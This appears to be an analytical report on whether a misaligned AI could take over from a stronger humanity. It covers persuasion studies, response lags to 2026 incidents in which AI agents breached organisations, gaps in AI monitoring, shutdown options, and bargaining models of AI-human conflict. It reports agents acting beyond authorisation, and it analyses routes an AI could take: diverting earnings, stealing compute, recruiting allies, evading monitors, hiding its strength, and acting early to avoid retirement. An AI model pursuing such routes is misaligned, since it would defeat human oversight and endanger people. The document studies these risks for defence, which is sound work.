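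The choice of cases is harder to defend. Kokotajlo already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, guessed that there would be others like them, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. When asked about failures, he mentioned six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas and starved or found little, and said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world. Three successes from one part of Europe within 30 years are probably not luck. They show that such conquests can happen, but not how often attempts succeed, which an AI would care about when deciding whether to try.

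A commenter on the talk suggested that conquest spreads like an epidemic. If each success brings an invader enough people for a larger one, the invader can keep growing until nobody is left to recruit, so the size of the conquest depends more on the size of the world than on the original advantage. If this is right, the search for a multiplier of 400 or 160,000 is partly misguided, because a much smaller advantage would be enough as long as the invader kept attracting allies. But the process has limits. Another commenter observed that premodern empires rarely exceeded about 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split within a generation.

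The Spanish also had a kind of surprise that an AI would lack. Atahualpa had no reason to expect that visitors would kidnap him in front of his own army. People have been arguing about AI takeover for decades, and they built the systems in question.

### Winning people over

An AI that needed allies would have to persuade them. The best evidence on whether it could comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with increasingly skilled people in four experiments. These covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 members of the public.

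In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Relative to that group, persuaders who were ordinary online workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems averaged about 13 points.

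Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They reached 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

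The AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well across human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants were also bad at telling when a persuader was giving false information.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of less than a pound may tell us little about real donations. The canvassers' pay supports this objection, since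 at £140 an hour a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised donations by about 7 pence.

The effects also faded. When the researchers resurveyed participants from the first three experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes earlier studies in which more of the effect lasted, though over a shorter period, with about half left after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

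In text, the AI's multiplier per conversation was about 1.5 against elite debaters and about 3 against canvassers asking for pennies. Both are far smaller than 400. But an AI can hold a great many conversations at once, and the number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. Reach depends on access to platforms and on people's willingness to talk, which intelligence doesn't automatically provide. This is one reason Linch places AI's persuasive ability outside the laboratory between that of an average person and an average professional.

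Experiments with consenting participants may also understate what a dishonest AI could do. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Linch describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich, who ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than 98% of human users, and some invented personal histories, such as having been raped.

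No experiment has tested whether an AI could persuade a technician to leave a server running against orders, or an officer to change sides. The Tlaxcalans had been enemies of the Aztecs for decades, so Cortés did not have to change their opinion of the Aztecs. If an AI looked for people who already wanted something it could provide, persuading them would be easier than changing a stranger's view of British policy.

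### Earning, stealing and inventing

Earning money is the safest route for an AI, but the wages go to its owner. Anthropic's agents work hours equivalent to 126,000 full-time jobs. If they earned $50,000 a year for each job, they would bring in $6.3 billion a year. An AI that secretly diverted 1% of that would collect $63 million a year and need almost 16,000 years to save $1 trillion, so it would have to invest the money or find a much larger income. Grace suggests that an AI that writes advertisements could also gain influence without receiving any money, by slipping in material that serves its own goals while still doing the job well.

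Theft is faster, but it creates victims with a reason to fight back. A thief can move cryptocurrency in seconds but cannot carry off a chip factory or run one without its staff. Computing time may be the most useful thing to steal, because an AI can use it directly and the owner might not notice the loss.

An invention could raise the multiplier itself. Kokotajlo suggests that modest improvements might be enough, such as a camera-equipped rifle that fires only when the barrel is pointing at the target, which would let soldiers shoot accurately without leaving cover. A commenter replied that, according to a press release, such a rifle already existed in 2013. This is a problem for anyone hoping to win with easy inventions, because other people are looking for them too.

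How far invention could go depends on how much room for improvement is left. Grace points out that nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than a competent adult, and that an AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. She guesses there is a lot of room overall. In a direct contest, even a small improvement can be decisive, but the advantage disappears if the other side gets it too. An AI prosecutor far better than any human would gain little against an equally good AI defence lawyer.

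### Whether intelligence is the source of power

Grace doubts that intelligence brings much power even among people. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than the people they represent. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. On her account, a person's power depends largely on having a job, a vote, legal rights and people who listen, and humans could refuse an AI all of these.

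Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and they attribute human power mainly to technology rather than brains. They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The donation experiment doesn't refute that prediction, because giving a few pence to charity is hardly against anyone's interests.

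A common reply is that people are too alike for comparisons among them to show what a large difference in intelligence would do. Grace answers that human abilities vary widely. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best and worst human players, while as few as 400 may separate an amateur from someone moving at random. That answer works for chess but is weaker for power. Nobody has thought a thousand times faster than other people or worked alongside a million copies of themselves, so human careers can't show how much either would help someone gain power.

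Grace's better argument is that an independent AI may have little advantage in making people's most important decisions if people can use AI tools to make them. A human with a calculator takes longer over a sum than a machine that does arithmetic internally, but the delay hardly matters when the decision is whether to buy a house. Commenters on her essay reply that people would slow down the AIs they work with, and that two AIs working together would beat a human paired with an AI. This disadvantage seems most likely to matter in work that moves too fast for a person to follow, such as defending a computer network during an attack. In a project that takes years, waiting a day for human approval makes very little difference.

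The sceptics are right that an AI would need tools and a position in society, but it might not have to acquire them itself. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them. By the end, the AI advisers are in charge and use the humans who obey them to suppress those who don't. To come to power this way, an AI would need to find a faction that could win with its help and would still depend on it afterwards, but it would never have to defeat an opponent with 400 times its resources on its own.

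## Whether human institutions would notice and act in time

Humanity's lead in resources checks an AI only if people realise they need to use it and do so while they still have it. Somebody has to detect that something is wrong, attribute it to a particular AI system, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. A delay at any step lengthens the response lag, and a mistake at an early step can waste the later ones. For example, a bank that notices missing money but blames a clerk instead of the AI that took it will sack the clerk and leave the AI running.

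### How far an AI could grow during the lag

Resources with a doubling time D grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a response lag L. The government affected by one incident in 2026 did not hear about it for 84 days. In that time, an AI's resources would grow by a factor of 1.17 if they doubled once a year, and by a factor of about 7 if they doubled every 30 days. The table gives original calculations for this lag and two others.

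| Response lag | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 84 days | 1.17 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 1 year | 2 | 8 | 4,600 |

The danger in sevenfold growth is that the AI could outgrow people's ability to stop it. Growing from $1 billion to $7 billion would still leave it with a tiny share of the world's $400 trillion of productive capital. Suppose its first visible act comes when it holds $1 billion, and the authorities could dismantle it until it passes $100 billion. Reaching that limit would take 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 years at one doubling a year and 199 days at one every 30 days. An 84-day response would be in time at either rate. But if the AI stays hidden until it holds $50 billion, it is only one doubling from the limit, and at the faster rate an 84-day response would come 54 days too late.

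In general, the longest people can wait after an AI's first visible act and still undo its growth is D × log₂(S/A), where D is the time the AI takes to double in size, A is its size at that first act, and S is the largest size people could undo. Nobody knows S, and it probably depends more on what the AI holds than on what its holdings are worth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to monitor and interrupt them. A widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because there may be some margin to spare, but the gap may already be unsafe even if it isn't widening.

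Factories take months or years to double in number, but copies of a program can spread much faster because the computers already exist. If an AI doubled its number of copies every day, a nine-day lag in responding would allow a 512-fold increase. The growth stops when the AI runs out of machines it can get into, so the security of ordinary computers partly determines how far it could spread during a slow response.

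### How long people took in 2026

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

A second case took much longer. On 18 June OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later. The government heard about it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did.

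According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face attack in July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Without that attack, the June access might have stayed hidden for longer. Anthropic had a similar problem, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that went back to April.

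These cases are weak evidence of how quickly people would notice an AI gathering resources, because none of the agents did that. An AI saving money or renting servers would leave payments, contracts and electricity bills. Banks and tax offices check such records for other reasons, which might make the AI easier to find. But a purchase through a front company can look entirely legal, whereas a break-in is suspicious as soon as anyone sees it. The cases are also a biased sample, since an incident that takes three years to discover would not be on the list yet. And the 84 days run only until the government heard the news, so they don't include the time needed for an effective response.

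Detection is also weaker than it should be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds that detection relies mainly on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with little checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently in a test than in use. People can also modify a publicly downloadable model and run it where no developer is monitoring it.

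When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026, they found a weakness of this kind. Agents could have used the flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Outside review succeeded in finding the flaw before an agent did serious harm with it. But the flaw means that the absence of alarms at OpenAI before the review was weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seemed.

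### Working out who did it

In 2025 RAND ran four exercises in which participants played the American president's senior national security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, and that these agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

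The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and would have wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the AI spread. They could not prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time, so guessing wrong in the first week could have ruined their response once they learned who was responsible.

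Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps are valuable because they don't have to wait until the attackers are identified, though they may not be enough to end the attack.

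The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of how well they would respond. The designers decided how far the AI had already spread, which largely explains why many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials or staff, and the rest were analysts.

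The scenario was also easier than a real attack might be, because the advisers received a definite answer after a week. OpenAI took nine days to attribute the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even though it had access to its own systems and was willing to publish what it found. If a stolen copy of an AI system carried out an attack from rented machines, investigators might have no developer's records to consult. A developer that feared lawsuits might also be slower to investigate.

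### Who would decide, and on what evidence

Even with good evidence, someone has to decide whether it is strong enough to act on. Somani and colleagues find no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, officials would have to argue about the standard of proof during the crisis.

A sensible threshold depends on the cost of acting. Suppose that isolating one data centre for a day costs $10 million, and leaving a real threat alone would cost $10 billion. Isolating it is worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real exceeds one in a thousand. If the only available response were to shut down networks across a country at a cost of $5 billion, the chance would have to exceed one in two. Officials with cheap, local measures can therefore act on much weaker evidence, and so much earlier. (The figures are only an illustration,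 and the calculation assumes that either response would work.)

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a graded scheme. An accidental loss of control would trip an automatic circuit breaker, while an AI working against people would face measures that escalated step by step. For cases where regaining control would be impossible, he recommends investing beforehand in making systems harder to attack. Automatic breakers would make the decision almost instant, but they would sometimes stop harmless systems, whose owners would want the breakers made less sensitive.

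So far, companies have made the fastest decisions. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September. The Press Trust of India gives the same date for the incident. If both are right, OpenAI acted within a day, whereas it had taken weeks to learn about the Medicare access.

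OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks during the summer. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted its external cyber evaluations. These decisions show that a company under heavy competitive pressure will sometimes stop profitable work because of a safety problem. But the companies chose when to stop and restart, and the pauses were short. It is much less clear that a company would stop for a year, or that its rivals would wait.

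Governments have more authority but have used less of it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose AI models. It can fine a company or ask it to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers could put strong pressure on a developer that wants European customers, but they would do less about an unreleased model that escaped during training in California, or about a copy whose operator did not intend to obey European law.

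*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 among several recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Auditors could help detect a problem sooner, but the accord gives nobody the power to order a shutdown if a company refuses one.

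Trump has also said that he does not want to slow AI down. At a summit in Shenzhen in November he called AI almost entirely positive and said that the United States would not allow global regulation to stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. He also urged caution about its negative side. A president who opposes regulation in general might still order the army into a data centre during an attack. The more likely effect of his position is that officials would have fewer inspectors, rehearsed plans and legal powers when the attack came.

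The leaders did agree on one limit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the United States and China want people involved in every military decision that uses AI. This would make it harder for an AI to gain command of weapons, but it could also slow the defence against an AI that acted in seconds, unless people had approved certain responses in advance.

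### What governments could physically do

Governments can cut the power to a building, disconnect a network, seize computers and arrest the people who run them. These are ordinary police work and do little damage compared with the harm a dangerous AI could do, but they require someone to know where the AI is.

Shutdowns are harder to carry out across a whole country. Participants in the RAND exercises thought the American government had little ability to shut down robots, vehicles and industrial control systems. They were unsure which ones were vulnerable and, Smith and colleagues report, wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug. Private companies build and operate most such systems, and many of the robots may come from abroad, so the government would need cooperation from firms it may never have dealt with. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines,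 since software commands might not work on a compromised machine. Others worried about the effect on civil rights and about who else might use the switches.

AI companies are working on their own emergency shutdown mechanisms. But researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A mechanism that works on a faulty program may fail against one that has already copied itself elsewhere.

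If an AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be extreme. In another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. The result would still be uncertain, because ordinary buildings provide some shielding and large data centres may provide more. The pulses would probably badly damage power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. If the AI survived on shielded machines or through stored copies, people would have destroyed the power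 and communications they needed to keep fighting it.

Another option is to shut down the internet. This would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but it would also disrupt essential services everywhere, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete because the internet has so many redundant connections. The remaining option is to release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. If it worked, this would do less damage to everyone else, but the idea is speculative, and people might lose control of that AI as well.

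Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. That seems right for the case he considers, an AI that has spread worldwide and can survive without people to maintain its hardware. No present AI could do that. He also deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. His study is strong evidence against waiting until an AI has spread everywhere, but it doesn't show that people would fail to stop one still running in only a few buildings.

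The harm done by stopping an AI rises steeply as it spreads. A developer that stops a training run loses some computing time and perhaps some revenue. A government that isolates a data centre inconveniences the centre's customers. Once the AI has reached many countries, stopping it may require measures that would themselves be disastrous. The formula for the longest acceptable lag leaves this out, because it treats every response before the limit as equally good.

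Making the first attack less harmful would reduce the need for a quick response. A forum post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, observes that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also stop a rogue state or an AI company that used one to seize power. Building defences that work against all of these opponents is a very ambitious goal. More modest defences could still help by slowing an AI down. In the formula, doubling D has the same effect as halving the time people take to respond.

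### A divided humanity

Humanity's resources belong to states and companies that compete with one another, and some of them could gain by helping an AI. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that an AI might win human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises to treat them well once it was in charge. These allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities might find it hard to see that anything was wrong.

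An AI might also strike a deal with a government. If 20 countries could host it and each independently had a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 64%. A small host would give the AI only a small share of the world's resources, and other countries could impose sanctions or attack. But Karnofsky thinks that, while the seriousness of the threat remained unclear, an AI with a protected base could build up enough weapons and allies to make them hesitate, as many small countries have done.

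Division among countries can help or hinder an AI seeking power. If the AI needed only somewhere to run, it could look for the most willing host. But several countries share the work of making advanced chips, so an AI that needed a steady supply of new ones would have to satisfy even the least willing supplier, or replace it.

Some people hope that rivalry would protect humanity. They compare it with the American constitution, which James Madison helped design so that each branch of government would resist the others' attempts to take its power. Governments, companies and other AI systems might likewise combine against any AI that was gaining power too fast, because each would lose out if it succeeded. The other AI systems would have particular reason to worry. If they helped overthrow humanity, they would be left with partners that had just betrayed humans, and they would have no people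 to maintain their servers.

The objection is that Madison's system depends on individual people being weak. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, and recruiting them takes time and alerts opponents, who can try to win over the same people. An AI can instead copy itself and could grow more capable on computers it already uses. With self-copying machines, it could eventually expand in remote places without human help. Its rivals would have to notice every such attempt. Copying has limits, because copies need chips and might develop different goals. Still, the objection seems largely right about thinking, which an AI can multiply by itself, but it is much weaker about physical power as long as an AI depends on human workers.

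Karnofsky makes a different objection to relying on a balance of power. If AI systems share goals that conflict with humanity's and can coordinate, their division among many companies and countries would not help. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of the AI systems compared with that of people. This conclusion is reasonable given his assumptions, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the systems would coordinate.

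In September 2026 the United States and China began to prepare for attacks in which neither side knows who is responsible, by agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The exercises suggest that both would need this reassurance. An investor quoted in the same article asks what will count as an "incident" and who will staff the channel on each side.

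A channel between the United States and China could save days at the attribution step, but it cannot make either country act on a warning. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi were friendly in public when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they were still at odds over AI chips and export controls. Even without an AI encouraging the suspicion, each government might suspect that a warning about a dangerous AI was a trick to make it switch off its best systems.

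### Whether warning signs would be enough

Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that there would probably be some warning signs before an AI takeover, but he doubts that they would be enough. Many people are more optimistic and expect weaker AI systems to fail in ways that alert everyone before a stronger one can succeed. Karnofsky compares a takeover to a revolution. Unrest is often visible beforehand, but people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. AI systems that understood this would mostly behave well while people gave them more work and more machines, and a few isolated incidents would not persuade the world to stop using them.

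The events of 2026 fit part of this description. Agents broke into other organisations' systems, the news spread around the world, and companies and governments went on using AI. But the warnings did change how developers acted. During its autumn pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The Tribune reports that some escaped and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

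This is evidence that early failures prompt defences, although the claims about how well those defences work come from OpenAI. It is also evidence of how incomplete a first round of repairs can be, since the September incident came two months after OpenAI identified its agents in the Hugging Face attack.

People may be slow to put a repair into effect even after they have found it. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. According to The Straits Times, the developers corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time, so users went on running the old program for months.

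Learning from failures is also biased, because people repair the weaknesses that careless systems reveal, and a system that hides its behaviour well may survive those repairs. If developers train a model to stop doing whatever their monitors catch, it may learn either to behave or to avoid the monitors, and the two can look the same for a while. Searching for flaws before any agent uses them, as OpenAI and its outside reviewers did, is less vulnerable to this problem than waiting for incidents.

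Karnofsky's argument requires an AI that can safely wait, but waiting has risks for an AI too. Developers replace their models every few months. A system that expects to be retired soon might act on a poor chance of success because it doesn't expect to get a better one. In that case people would probably see several clumsy attempts before a capable one. A system that expected its successors to share its goals would have much less reason to hurry.

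## Whether a stronger humanity and a rising AI would fight or bargain

An AI that started a war with humanity might lose, and even a victory would destroy things it wanted. The argument from resources therefore implies that an AI facing a much stronger humanity would comply or trade instead of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, applied similar reasoning to states. He showed that under very broad conditions two rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to a risky and destructive war, so it is puzzling that they sometimes fight anyway.

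In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to conflict between AI and people. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, acting alone or together, whose goals conflict with humanity's. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would have no need to bargain with people.

### What each side expects from a war

Suppose humanity and an AI are dividing resources with a total value of 1. The AI's present share is q, its chance of winning a war is p, and a war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. The winner takes the rest. On average, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity. The AI prefers war to the present division when p(1 − d) is greater than q.

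A deal that gives the AI a share x is better than war for both sides when

p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The upper limit is the whole pot minus what humanity expects from fighting. If the AI has a 30% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of everything, the AI expects 24% from war and humanity expects 56%. Both sides therefore do better than war under any deal that gives the AI between 24% and 44%. The width of this range always equals d, the share war would destroy, because a deal preserves that share for the two sides to divide.

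Goldstein's paper gives the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what humanity expects from war, not the most it would concede. In the example, this would allow deals that gave the AI up to 56%, but giving it even 50% would leave humanity with less than it expects from fighting. The slip doesn't affect Goldstein's conclusion that some deal is always better for both sides, provided they agree about p and can trust each other to keep their word.

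### Why a small share deters so little

The model poses a problem for the argument from resources, because an AI with very little has very little to lose. Suppose it holds a thousandth of the pot and war would destroy a fifth, so q = 0.001 and d = 0.2. The AI gains from fighting if its chance of winning, p, is above 0.001/0.8 = 0.00125, or 1 in 800. This example is original to this report and assumes that the AI is risk-neutral, meaning that it will take any gamble that improves its average result.

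Making the war more destructive would do little to deter the AI. Even if the war destroyed 90% of everything, the AI would still gain from fighting if its chance of winning were above 1%.

Humanity's strength matters because it keeps the AI's chance of winning low. But the smaller the AI's share of resources, the closer to certain its defeat must be for it to prefer peace. Whether an AI with so few resources could have even a 1 in 800 chance of winning depends on how far its intelligence can make up for the lack.

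People could also offer the AI more. If its chance of winning were 1%, it would expect 0.8% of the pot from a war, so a 1% share would satisfy it. Humanity could concede anything less than 20.8% and still do better than by fighting. Conceding a share is risky, though, because other AI systems might make the same threat and this one might use its share to gain more power.

The table changes one assumption of the example at a time. These are also original calculations.

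| What changes | Chance of winning above which the AI gains by fighting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 800 |
| People raise the AI's share to 1% | 1 in 80 |
| Defeat is as bad for the AI as losing a further 1% of the pot | 1 in 74 |
| Each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the last | 1 in 28 |
| The AI expects peace to bring it 10% of the pot | 1 in 8 |

(The fourth row values a share at its square root, so that four times the resources are worth only twice as much.)

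The AI's prospects matter most. If it expects to prosper in peace, it has something to lose by fighting, even if it owns almost nothing yet. But if it expects its developer to delete it next month, it has nothing to lose, and in this model it would gain from fighting if it had any chance of success.

### When an AI would attempt a takeover

Goldstein's model assumes that the AI wants as much of the pot as it can get. Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI set out the idea of correction, has since described more fully what would have to be true for an AI to rationally try to take over the world.

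To attempt a takeover, the AI would need to be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and to know enough about the world to notice that takeover is an option. It would also need to care about what happens in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to be useful. An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that would put it in charge next year.

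Finally, takeover has to be the AI's best choice. Carlsmith considers how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how much more it would gain from a successful one, and how strongly it objects to the steps involved, such as lying or killing. The chance of success matters too, and so does how bad failure would be. The following formula is an original way of combining these considerations. Let S be the value of a successful takeover to the AI, after allowing for its objections to the steps. Let F be the value of a failed attempt and B the value of the best peaceful alternative. The AI attempts a takeover when pS + (1 − p)F is greater than B, which means when

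p > (B − F)/(S − F)

The bargaining model is the special case where S = 1 − d, F = 0 and B = q. But an AI could value these outcomes quite differently. If it valued peace at 90, success at 100 and failure at 0, it would need a better than 90% chance of winning to prefer fighting.

When success is certain, the consequences of failure no longer matter, and the AI attempts a takeover whenever S is even slightly greater than B. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky depend heavily on a similar assumption, that some AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. Having many routes would also weaken any prohibitions developers had trained into the AI. A system that refused to kill might find a plan that involved no killing, or only acts it didn't count as killing.

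If an AI has only a few routes to power and success is uncertain, its other motives matter much more. Fairly crude training against deception or hacking might then be enough to close those routes, but an AI with too many inhibitions would be useless to its owners. The best argument for humanity's resources as a deterrent seems to be that, by making success doubtful, a strong humanity could restrain an AI that was fairly content with peace, though it might not restrain one that wanted everything.

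Researchers disagree about how many AI systems would want everything. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that this shows AI systems would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might have slightly wrong goals, such as caring too much about people drinking green tea, without being willing to disempower humanity to achieve them.

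Thorstad also told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a good answer in a conversation may not predict what a system does when it has a task to finish. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, although their developers had not asked them to. But those break-ins were far from a bid for world power, so they don't refute Thorstad's point about degree.

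### Why the stronger side might strike first

In the model so far, the balance of power has been fixed. If the AI is growing stronger, humanity has to consider how strong the AI will be later, and this could make humanity the side that attacks. When a declining power attacks a rising one before the balance shifts, it is called a preventive war.

An original example shows how this could happen even if both sides know all the odds. There are two periods, each with a pot of size 1. Humanity would have a 95% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance later. A war now would destroy a fifth of each pot, and the winner would keep the rest. Fighting now is therefore worth 2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 1.52 to humanity.

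At best, peace would give humanity the whole pot now and the most the AI would concede later. By then the AI would expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, so it would concede at most 0.44. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.44 to humanity, and humanity does better by attacking, even if the AI offers everything it has today.

The AI expects only 0.08 from fighting now, so both sides would prefer to war a deal that gave humanity 1.6 over the two periods and the AI 0.4. Humanity would receive all of the first pot and 0.6 of the second. But humanity knows in advance that when the second period came, the AI could expect 0.56 by fighting, more than the 0.4 it would have under the deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

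Modest changes to the numbers would make peace possible. Humanity would have no reason to attack if its later chance of winning were above 40%, or if a war destroyed more than about 23% of the pot. But stopping an AI early might destroy only 1% of the pot, for example if it just meant switching off some servers. Acting now would then be worth 1.88, compared with at most 1.31 for waiting.

This partly supports the idea of humanity as an older power, because stopping rising AI systems early is a way of checking them. But it undermines the hope that a humanity that does this would live peacefully beside them. An AI that understood the calculation would have a strong reason to seem weaker than it was, because in the example it expects 0.08 from fighting now and at least 0.56 if it reaches the second period unharmed. How often it could get that far depends on how soon people notice its growth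 and decide what to do.

Goldstein considers such power shifts especially likely with AI because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. As examples of preventive action, he cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and, in the view of some scholars, Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. Gradual shifts are less dangerous because the two sides can keep renegotiating as the balance changes, while a sudden jump may leave the declining side no time to find allies or reach a new agreement.

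Some of the things people and AI systems might bargain over would change the balance of power between them. Goldstein compares these to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives an advantage to whoever holds it. If the two sides bargained over an AI's right to improve itself, any compromise that allowed some improvement would make the AI stronger in the next negotiation. An AI that accepted an off-switch would lose much of its ability to resist whatever people demanded next.

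His remedy is to cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit the use of AI to improve AI. In the example, these limits would make peace possible if they kept humanity's later chance of winning above 40%. They would also have to bind every developer, including those with the most to gain from breaking them.

### Disagreement about who would win

Two sides may also fight because each is too confident. If the AI thinks its chance of winning is pA and humanity thinks the AI's chance is pH, no deal can satisfy both when

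pA − pH > d/(1 − d)

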